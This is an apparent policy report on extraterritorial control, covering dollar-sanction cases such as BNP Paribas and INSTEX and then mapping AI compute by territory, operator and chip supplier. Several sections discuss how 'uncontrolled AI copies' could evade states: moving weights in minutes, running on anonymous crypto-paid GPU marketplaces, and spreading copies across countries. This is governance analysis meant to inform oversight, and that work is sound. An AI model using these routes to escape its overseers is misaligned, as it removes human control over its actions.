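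Staff got the payments past the American filters by leaving out Sudanese names. In one case, staff instructed colleagues to pay a French bank "without mentioning Sudan to N.Y." The subsidiary also used banks outside Sudan and the United States, which it called "satellite banks". A Sudanese bank moved its dollars to a satellite bank's account in Geneva, and the satellite bank then sent the money through New York under its own name. Staff often spaced the two transfers a day or two apart so that investigators could not match them.

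In 2004, after regulators criticised its New York branch, BNP Paribas switched most of the Sudanese payments to an unrelated American bank. Its lawyers had suggested that this might protect it from penalties. When compliance officers in Geneva raised concerns at a meeting in 2005, a senior executive from Paris dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes. By the summer of 2006 the lawyers had warned that the switch would not protect the bank, and the bank had acknowledged in its own policy that foreign banks must follow American sanctions when they handle dollars. But the Sudanese business was profitable and continued for almost another year, until OFAC intervened.

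BNP Paribas probably accepted such a large penalty because losing dollar clearing altogether would have cost it more. A trial would have put its access to dollars at risk, and its defence was weak because its own emails and legal advice showed what its staff knew. The Justice Department said the bank's long misconduct and failure to cooperate fully had ruled out a milder settlement. Under the settlement, New York's financial regulator suspended dollar clearing for one year, and only for the parts of the business most involved. Thirteen employees had to leave, including the group's chief operating officer.

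BNP Paribas paid about 128 times what it had gained, whereas Binance paid about 2.7 times its profit from American users. The agreement set the bank's fine at $140 million, twice its gain of about $70 million. The other $8.83 billion of the penalty was the value of the payments themselves. According to BNP Paribas, the settlement led to an exceptional charge of €5.8 billion in a single quarter.

Other banks learned that using a different American bank would not protect them, and that the penalty could be many times the profit. The Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, said his office's seven cases against large banks since 2009 had brought in about $12 billion and fundamentally changed how banks worked. A prosecutor has an interest in saying this, but a few years later banks were reluctant to handle even lawful trade with Iran, which suggests he was largely right. Still, Sudan had used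 the dollar system for years before the United States stopped the payments, and the punishment came seven years later.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a theory of why the United States has this power. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that global networks tend to develop hubs through which most traffic passes, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against others.

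Hubs form because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. A bank that joins SWIFT, for example, can reach every other member. SWIFT began carrying messages in 1977 for about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories, and carried 6.5 billion messages a year. Its founders wanted a faster and safer replacement for the telex, not a tool of foreign policy. A rival network would now have to persuade thousands of banks to switch at about the same time.

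A state that controls a hub can watch the traffic through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", and can cut users off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". American investigators used records of dollar payments to build cases against foreign banks, and the threat to close those banks' accounts made the cases hard to resist.

This power reaches even firms that don't want American customers, whereas a large market affects only firms that want to sell there. The Dubai trading company may never sell anything to an American, but it still needs New York banks because its suppliers want to be paid in dollars.

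Besides owning the hub, a state needs laws and institutions that let it give orders to the companies that run it. Farrell and Newman compare finance with the internet, where a large share of traffic also passes through American companies and cables. They argue that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off whole countries. A state also needs allies when the hub is abroad. SWIFT, for example, is based in Belgium, and it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after the EU ordered it to.

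Farrell and Newman's theory excludes commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. This limit matters for Iran because a tanker can carry its oil to China without passing through any hub that the United States governs, although insuring and paying for the oil may require one.

### Why INSTEX failed

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. He also brought back American sanctions, many of them aimed at foreign firms. European governments wanted to preserve the agreement, and the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". But European companies could no longer find banks willing to handle trade with Iran.

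France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to get around this problem. It was meant to match payments so that no money had to cross Iran's border. Suppose a French company sells €1 million of medicine to Iran, and a German company buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. INSTEX would have the German importer pay the French exporter, and a partner company in Iran would have the medicine's buyer pay the pistachio grower.

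INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, for about €500,000 of medicine. Its ten government shareholders decided to close it in March 2023. They blamed Iran, saying it had blocked every proposal after the 2020 transaction for political reasons, according to the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023). Financial Tribune's *Europe’s Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure* reported that Iran's foreign ministry replied that Europe was covering up its own failure to become financially independent of the United States.

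Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, by a co-author of the first public proposal for such a company, puts most of the blame on Europe. Governments invested little money, and officials in finance ministries and central banks often resisted helping a project designed to weaken American sanctions. The scheme also needed roughly balanced trade, but Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, when the United States cancelled its waivers, and then sold Iran far more than it bought. If Iran bought €10 million of goods and sold only €2 million, INSTEX would have had to find the other €8 million, and governments never worked out how to fund such a gap.

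Iran's obstruction explains why INSTEX completed only one transaction, but not why it never attempted the oil trade that Iran cared about. INSTEX could replace a bank transfer but could not protect a European company from losing its American customers. A carmaker or oil company with large sales in the United States would still have risked far more than it could earn in Iran, so INSTEX dealt mainly in medicine and other humanitarian goods, where the risk was lowest.

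### Other currencies, crypto-assets and shadow tankers

Countries under sanctions have had more success with methods that avoid large Western firms. Russia settles most of its trade with China in roubles and yuan, so those payments do not need to clear in New York. But switching currency does not remove the threat of secondary sanctions. In December 2023 President Biden authorised them against foreign banks that served Russia's war industry, and several Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, including some in yuan. These banks still needed dollars to serve their other customers.

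Banks that have already lost access to dollars make better partners for other sanctioned firms. VTB, one of Russia's largest banks, had little American business left to lose after the United States and its allies cut it off in 2022. The Treasury has since sanctioned it again, this time for helping Iran, according to the US Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*. Each firm that the United States cuts off can become a channel for the others, but these firms still need banks elsewhere to reach the wider economy. The Treasury has also targeted those connections, as *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* shows.

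Crypto-assets let people transfer value without a correspondent bank. North Korea has relied on them most heavily, largely by stealing them. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A thief can move stolen crypto-assets in minutes, but usually still needs an exchange or a broker to turn them into money that can buy fuel or machine parts.

Crypto-assets have hubs too. Many users prefer stablecoins, which are tied to the value of a currency, and the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. In March 2025 the Russian exchange Garantex suspended its services after Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $28 million in its wallets. Russian users could still turn to a rouble stablecoin that a company in Kyrgyzstan had recently launched. Gold and cash are harder to freeze but slower to move, and the US Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast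 Targets Iran’s Proxy Networks* describes sanctions on a network that smuggled both.

Iran and Russia move much of their oil on shadow tankers, which hide their owners, use false or obscure flags and switch off their tracking signals. Many sail without insurance from the large Western firms, which would refuse to cover them. The seller faces higher shipping costs and usually has to offer buyers a discount. If oil sells for $70 a barrel on the open market, and Iran gives a $7 discount and spends an extra $3 on shipping, it earns $60. The sanctions have then cost it a seventh of its revenue without stopping the sale.

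The 2026 evidence on how well Iran's methods work is mixed. In August, Press TV's *Iran's oil sales to China hold steady despite US economic war* (2026) reported that sales had barely changed that year, but Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which benefits from that claim. However, CBS News' *If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran* also cited analysts who expected Iran to survive the new campaign unless the United States imposed meaningful sanctions on China. National Herald's *US launches 'Operation Economic Outcast' against Iran* (2026) reported that China refused to cooperate with the campaign.

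*Iran's Shadow Tanker Fleet Has Officially Run Dry* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative American site Townhall, reported that by late October the tankers had run out of oil under a US blockade. If the report is right, the blockade may have done what years of financial pressure had not. That would be poor evidence for the power of sanctions, since a country can blockade another's ports without controlling any part of the financial system.

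### Do sanctions weaken the dollar?

Each time the United States uses the dollar to coerce other countries, it gives them a reason to use the dollar less. Concern about this grew after the United States and its allies froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. The dollar's share of central banks' reserves fell from about 71% in 1999 to about 58% at the end of 2024, according to IMF figures. The decline was gradual and began long before 2022, so sanctions cannot explain most of it.

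The dollar's role in payments and trading, which matters more for American jurisdiction, has barely shrunk. The Bank for International Settlements found that the dollar was on one side of 89% of all currency trades in April 2025, up slightly from three years earlier. This fits Farrell and Newman's account of networks. A company that gives up dollars on its own loses access to buyers and sellers, while everyone else keeps trading in dollars.

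But a global average can hide changes in the trade that sanctions are meant to stop. If Russia, Iran and their main partners stop using dollars with each other, the dollar's global share will hardly move, but the United States will lose much of its hold over those countries. A payment in yuan between a Russian bank and a small Chinese one leaves no record in New York, so US investigators lose information as well as the chance to block the money.

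### When a chokepoint works

These cases suggest that a state can control conduct abroad through a chokepoint when four conditions are met: there are few suppliers, users have no ready substitute, the intermediaries have much to lose, and the state is willing to accept the consequences of cutting them off.

| Condition | Dollar services from global banks | Iranian oil sold to China |
|---|---|---|
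| Few suppliers | Several banks clear dollars, but all must obey US law | Many tanker owners and traders |
| No ready substitute | Other currencies are less widely accepted | Buyers can pay in yuan |
| Intermediaries with much to lose | Global banks depend on their American accounts | Some banks and refineries have little American business |
| A state willing to bear the cost | Large fines cost the United States little | Cutting off a major Chinese bank could disrupt American trade and provoke retaliation |

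Whether a service is a chokepoint depends less on how many suppliers it has than on how many governments those suppliers answer to. Ten clearing banks in New York are a single chokepoint because one government can give orders to all of them. If a service has two suppliers in rival countries, each government can protect its own supplier, so there may be no chokepoint.

Shadow tankers and stolen crypto-assets are worse than ordinary shipping and banking, but a government that needs money for a war will use them anyway. A company usually will not accept such poor substitutes just to lower its tax bill slightly. The same chokepoint can therefore control most businesses but fail against a few determined states.

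A state can act against people who do not fear its punishment by threatening the companies that serve them. BNP Paribas eventually came to fear American prosecutors even though the Sudanese government, which it served, did not. The same approach could work against AI copies, even uncontrolled ones, if the companies that supply their chips and cloud computing know whom they are serving and could be hurt by punishment.

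## Where can AI run, and which states can reach the machines?

Most of the chips that run large AI models are in data centres that governments can find. About three-quarters of the world's capacity in large GPU clusters is in the United States. American companies also run roughly half the data centre capacity elsewhere, as far as public records show. The US government can therefore put pressure on AI computing much as it does on dollar payments. It has less influence over Chinese clouds, privately owned servers and small rental markets.

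The machines matter most when AI copies are uncontrolled, because the business that runs the data centre may be the only party able to obey an order to stop the copies.

### Counting cloud regions

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) mapped AI computing across the cloud regions of nine large providers: three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). They found 225 regions, of which 132 had accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. These 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had at least some chips suited to training new models. The other nine had only chips for inference, which means running an already trained model. Brazil was the only country in South America with any accelerators in these clouds, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

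The Decoder reports who runs the 132 regions, which gives a very different picture from where they are:

| | Regions with accelerators on its territory | Regions with accelerators run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union | 27 | 6 (all European companies) |
| Elsewhere | 57 | Not covered |

American companies run at least 61 of these regions outside the United States, and Chinese companies run at least 17 outside China. Foreign companies run at least 21 of the 27 regions in the EU. The nine companies in the census all come from the same three places, so it may miss local providers in countries such as Japan and India.

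Counting regions shows which types of chip a customer can rent in each place but not how many there are, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. For an earlier census, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, and none could or would give numbers. The United States has only a fifth of the regions with accelerators, but Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and that China had 15%.

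### The Gulf and the smaller rental companies

Six large providers opened 15 cloud regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon's new locations included Mexico, New Zealand, Taiwan and Thailand.

The Gulf states have changed most. In October 2023 the earlier census found three cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), none of which offered the GPUs it tracked. The American company Oracle now runs a cloud for the Abu Dhabi government with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the US think tank CNAS. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 5 gigawatts could run 2.5 million chips. But developers often delay or cancel projects of this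 size.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places to build data centres, mainly because large projects move fastest there. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American facility less than a one-year delay. If war in the Middle East delayed projects in the UAE by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth place. These rankings only weakly support the premise that mobile actors settle where the rules are lightest. Developers do avoid slow permitting, which is a kind of rule, but a country could approve data centres quickly and still strictly regulate what runs inside them.

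Smaller companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, often called neoclouds, make the machines harder to map. OpenAI rents chips from one of them, CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and re-rents them to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The Oxford census does not cover neoclouds. A newer automated count by the OECD does not yet include CoreWeave, Oracle or Huawei, so it would miss the Abu Dhabi cloud.

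### Three layers of control

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three things that people often conflate: which country the computers are in, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. In Abu Dhabi, for example, the computers are in the UAE, but the data centre company, Oracle, and the chip supplier, Nvidia, are both American.

Each layer gives a government different powers. The UAE can inspect the building, seize the servers or cut off the electricity. The United States cannot send police to Abu Dhabi, but it can order Oracle to hand over records or drop a customer if American law allows it. It can also stop Nvidia from selling more chips, but the 4,000 already there would keep working.

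Chip supply is the most concentrated layer. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a university research institute. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

A government has the firmest control when the computers are on its territory and its own companies run them. In the Oxford census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet that standard. If the chips must also be domestic, the European countries no longer qualify. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any government computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

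### The study of 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States to find out how often the US has leverage over a project through its operator. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, then checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it found. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. Few projects disclosed their number of chips, so they used investment as a rough measure of size. Investment totalled $360 billion, including projects that had not yet been built.

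| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for about half of the investment, because their projects are much larger. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

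The biggest weakness in the data is that 36% of investment has no known operator, so the American companies' share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. Where the operator is known, they account for about 75%. The researchers also found little public information about China, so the 5% for Chinese operators is almost certainly too low. They asked Perplexity about "sovereign compute projects", a phrase that may have favoured projects governments promote over ordinary commercial data centres. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building in the Gulf.

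Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could claim authority over. They started from an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%.

With the 56% figure for AI projects, the result is 80%. The formula wrongly assumes that American companies run the same share of capacity in China as they do everywhere else. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough correction. If 75% of AI capacity is in the United States, 15% is in China and beyond American reach, and US companies run 56% of the remaining 10%, the total is about 81%. Both estimates rest on incomplete data. They also count legal claims, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would often have to negotiate with the host country before using one.

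### The CLOUD Act and its Chinese counterparts

The best-known American law of this kind, the CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute about emails. In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for messages that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed. Congress settled the matter by passing the Act in 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider under US jurisdiction must now hand over data that it controls, wherever it keeps them, if it receives a valid warrant or similar order. The choice of region therefore "isn't a legal firewall" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and a German firm that picks Amazon's Frankfurt region still has a provider subject to American court orders.

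With such an order, investigators could find out who rented the machines behind a group of AI copies, how that customer paid and what files it stored. But the Act covers only access to data. In Farrell and Newman's terms, it lets the United States watch a hub but not close it. Making Amazon switch off a customer's computers would take another law, such as sanctions.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 imposes a general duty on Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. It has no procedure comparable to a provider's right to contest an American order in court. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An American investigator who traced an AI copy to a data centre near Beijing would therefore need the Chinese government's help. If the copy were in an Alibaba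 data centre in Germany, the investigator could at least ask the German police to go there.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments should regulate AI developers partly through the companies that rent them computing power. Suppose a start-up wants to rent 5,000 AI chips for three months. The cloud company would first establish who owns the start-up. It would then record how many chips the start-up used and for how long, which it needs for billing anyway. If the use passed a set threshold, the cloud company would report this to the government or check that the start-up had met its legal duties. If the government found a serious violation, the cloud company would close the account. It could do most of this without reading the start-up's files.

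Only parts of this scheme are law. American sanctions bar US cloud companies, like US banks, from serving sanctioned people and firms, so the companies have to screen customers' names. Since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has also required a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies that are headquartered, or have parent companies, in China and certain other countries. The rule gives everyone in the chain a reason to find out who the final customer is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises data centre operators to assess how the rule affects their checks on customers.

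A general duty to verify identity would go further. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who train certain large models. The proposal had not become law by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The verification requirement rested on an older order from 2021. Heim and colleagues' wider plan, in which cloud companies would also check whether developers comply with AI rules, is also a proposal.

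AI computing most resembles banking in how few suppliers it has. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five must obey the US government, as the New York clearing banks must. Many of their customers would also struggle to find a substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use, so a cloud company could interrupt their work by closing an account.

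Cloud companies resemble clearing banks less closely in what they can see. A clearing bank can check every payment, but a cloud company that rents 10,000 chips to a reseller may know only the reseller. Similarly, the New York banks saw only the "satellite banks" that BNP Paribas used for its Sudanese clients. The 71% also overstates how much the five companies could police as cloud providers, since it includes chips they keep for themselves, and one of the five, Meta, has no cloud business.

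### What lies outside

The largest block of computing beyond American reach is in China. Europe 2031 estimates from Epoch AI's data that China has about 11% of the world's AI computing, measured by power use. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, where both the territory and the operators are beyond American reach. But many of these chips are American designs that China cannot yet replace. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. A company that moved its AI copies to a Chinese cloud would escape many American orders, but would become subject to Chinese ones and have to share a limited supply of chips.

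Privately owned servers are harder to find. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that smuggled chips in China probably went to private clusters, because a public cloud that openly offered them would risk its other business with Nvidia. Epoch AI found that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips. They would be a small fraction of the world's total, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, but they could still run a very large number of AI copies. Running just a few copies takes far less hardware. A single server with eight high-end accelerators fits in an ordinary office and can run some of the large models whose weights developers have published. The local police can seize such a server only if they know it is there.

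Owners of spare accelerators also rent them to strangers through online marketplaces, some of which accept crypto-assets and do not ask who the customer is. Neither the Oxford census nor Epoch AI's figures measure this market. Epoch AI lists a significant minority of the world's chips under "Other" owners, but it has no full breakdown of who those owners are. These marketplaces matter little for a large company, which needs thousands of connected chips and a supplier it can sue, but more for uncontrolled AI copies, which have no legal identity to show a cloud company.

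### Sovereign clouds

Many governments dislike depending on American providers and are paying for alternatives called "sovereign" clouds or "sovereign AI". CNAS counted 185 government-backed projects by June 2026, 59% of them for infrastructure such as data centres. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed.

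Many companies also want local suppliers. In a November 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, which SiliconANGLE cites, 61% of 241 chief information officers in Western Europe said they would shift towards local cloud companies because of geopolitics.

What a sovereign cloud changes depends on which of the three layers it covers:

| Cloud | Territory | Operator | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's EU sovereign region | German | American-owned | American |
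| Oracle's cloud in Abu Dhabi | Emirati | American | American |
| Deutsche Telekom's AI cloud with Nvidia | German | German | American |
| Huawei's cloud in China, on its own chips | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |

Suppose a German hospital moves its AI system from a data centre in Virginia to Amazon's sovereign region. Germany gains the power to inspect and seize the machines, and the United States keeps much of its hold over Amazon, so more governments can reach the system than before. If the hospital chooses Deutsche Telekom instead, the United States can no longer act through an American operator. It still has some leverage because Deutsche Telekom owns most of T-Mobile US and, like BNP Paribas, has a great deal to lose in America. The United States could also bar Nvidia from selling the company more chips.

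American providers prefer arrangements that leave them in charge. They offer data storage within a chosen country, local staff and limits on where a model may run. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI after training, notes that customers of the AI company Anthropic can choose to have their requests processed only in the United States or anywhere in the world. According to CIO Dive, a Stanford HAI brief concluded that such products often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies without ending it.

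Some governments now demand full operational control or even majority local ownership, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*. Critics think such demands go too far. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argues that Europe would gain more from faster building permits and a larger electricity grid than from excluding providers by nationality. Those reforms would get more data centres built, but they would not stop a foreign government from giving orders to the companies that run them.

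American companies are still involved in at least half of the national projects CNAS tracks. More than three-fifths of the projects have disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. But the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% when CNAS first published the index in April 2026 to 37% in data through June. If that continues, the United States will be able to give orders to fewer operators abroad and will have to rely more on its control of chip sales.

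AI copies on a locally run cloud are still subject to the host state's law, because that state controls both the site and the operator. This control also lets the state decide whether anyone else's orders take effect there. A government could use this power to enforce its own strict rules, or to shelter foreign AI firms in return for fees, as Switzerland once sheltered foreign depositors.

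## How easily can AI workloads move to avoid a rule?

To get such shelter, a company would have to move its AI copies there. It could send the model in minutes, but finding enough AI chips to serve its customers could take months or years. A company that is legally responsible for its copies therefore can't move nearly as easily as its files can. Chinese developers have still worked around American chip controls by renting chips in other countries, and in November 2026 the United States extended its controls to large rentals.

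### Sending the weights

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored as one byte. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, published a model of about this size, Kimi K2, in July 2025. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second needs

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds,

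or a little over 13 minutes. Real transfers run somewhat below a line's full speed.

| Speed of connection | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second (a home connection) | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |

The transfer is also cheap. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, put the electricity needed to send data at about 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. At that rate, sending the whole model would take 60 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in two days. A cloud company typically charges around $100 to send a terabyte out of its network. A company could also put the file on a portable drive and fly it to another country.

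### What the model needs on arrival

For a model to answer requests quickly, its weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators that run it. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 1 terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s. A company would probably use two servers of eight chips each, which would leave some memory for conversations in progress. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has more than 2 terabytes, enough to hold the whole model.

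A business with millions of customers needs far more. Suppose it serves them from 50,000 AI chips in Virginia and wants to move to Malaysia. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it needs 100 megawatts of power there. The file arrives in 13 minutes, but if the business can find only 2,000 free chips, it can move just 4% of its service.

Available chips may not be enough either. Cloud companies limit how many accelerators a customer can start without approval, and they usually rent out large blocks under long contracts. The customer also needs a way to pay that the provider accepts. Finally, the customer's software must work on the chips, and a program written for Nvidia's accelerators won't run unchanged on Huawei's. Engineers may need weeks or months to adapt and test it.

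If the destination has no spare capacity, the company has to wait for someone to build more. Qu and colleagues report that large data centres usually take one to two years to bring into service, while new power lines take four to eight. Data centres in Northern Virginia wait five to seven years for a grid connection, and some in the United Kingdom reportedly face waits of more than a decade.

These delays give companies a reason to build abroad other than avoiding rules. Qu and colleagues simulated companies putting new data centres where power is plentiful and sending the work there by fibre-optic cable. In the simulation, this brought more than 95% of the delayed capacity into service by 2030 and cut construction costs by 44% to 47%. The best locations were in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula.

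The simulation covers energy, water, land, network connections and financing risk, but export controls could rule out some of the sites. For example, exporting advanced American chips to the Gulf states requires a licence. The study therefore shows how much computing could move if governments allowed it, and the movement it describes takes years.

### Running a model and training one

A company can run copies in small, separate groups. If each set of weights needs 16 chips, a company with 1,600 chips can run 100 sets, with ten in each of ten countries, and move them one at a time. Distance matters little for most uses. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to go from Frankfurt to Virginia and back, which a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice.

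Training a leading model is much harder to move. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so they need very fast links and usually sit at one site or a few connected ones. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, the level at which a since-revoked US order required developers to report. If each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. The developer could save its progress and resume abroad, but only if another cluster of that size were free.

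Many AI rules apply to training, which is harder to move than the computing used to run a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but *Beyond Training* points out that neither this threshold nor the American one counted the computing used to run a model. A developer can often get better results from a smaller model by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In the paper's illustration, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24. The developer would then fall below the EU's threshold and do more of its computing when running the model, which is easier to move.

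### Failover and regional limits

Companies already move AI workloads between countries for ordinary reasons. With failover, a company keeps the same model loaded in two cloud regions, and software redirects requests to the second if the first breaks down. The switch can take seconds because the company has already paid for the machines. A company that uses 1,000 accelerators in Frankfurt must keep another 1,000 available in Dublin if it wants Dublin to take over completely. Operators can also send jobs that can wait, such as summarising an archive overnight, to places where electricity is cheaper or cleaner.

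The software that spreads work across regions can also confine it to one. Suppose a German hospital's contract requires processing in Germany. The provider marks the hospital's account so that the software sends its requests only to machines in Germany. When those machines are full, the requests wait or fail instead of going to Ireland. Customers of large cloud companies can also block their staff from starting machines outside chosen regions.

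These limits work well if the provider wants to keep its promise, but a customer cannot normally see which machine answered a request. According to *Beyond Training*, the available methods for monitoring and checking how models run are reliable only when the operator cooperates. A dishonest operator could tamper with the technical proof of what its machines are running. A regulator that relied on regional limits would therefore need the power to inspect the provider's records and punish the provider for false ones.

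### How Chinese developers rented chips abroad

The best-documented case of companies moving AI work to get around a rule began with American export controls. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has repeatedly tightened limits on advanced chips for China. The licence requirement depends on where a buyer has its headquarters, as the bureau's guidance restated in May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having a Singaporean subsidiary buy the chips.

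But a Malaysian data centre could buy the chips and rent them to the Chinese company. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre company GDS, told Asia Times that the controls restricted shipments of chips but not the movement of AI data. Chinese developers could train a model in Southeast Asia and then bring it home to use.

Several reports describe Chinese firms training AI models abroad to use Nvidia chips. In June 2025, the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, a machine-written summary of press reports, described Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. In November 2025, The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.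 TechSpot's summary of the same Financial Times investigation said that foreign companies owned the data centres and that the arrangements complied with American rules at the time. The work had shifted abroad steadily since April 2025, when Washington moved to tighten its controls.

That timing supports the premise that actors who can move go where the rules allow what they want to do. However, the companies went to nearby countries that had the chips, rather than seeking out the world's lightest AI laws. They were also banned from buying the best chips for use at home, which is a much stronger reason to move than a somewhat higher cost.

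By 2026 the rentals had become a political issue in Washington. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice. Moonshot then sought Nvidia chips from European rental companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). It mainly wanted them for running models but also asked about clusters for training, according to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

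Supply was already tightening before the US government acted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a "51% non-Chinese quota" and that a rack of B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market. The next day, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described documents seen by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China containing these banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would have covered 256 chips, enough to hold 32 copies of a trillion-parameter model's weights but far too few to train a leading model.

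### The US rule of November 2026

The rule of 19 November, which requires a licence for chips that will provide "significant" computing to companies from China and certain other countries, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out further parts of the rule:

- If a data centre starts serving such companies after it has received its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence.
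- Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient belongs to an American group and the supplier reports the deal.
- Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt from the limit on remote access.

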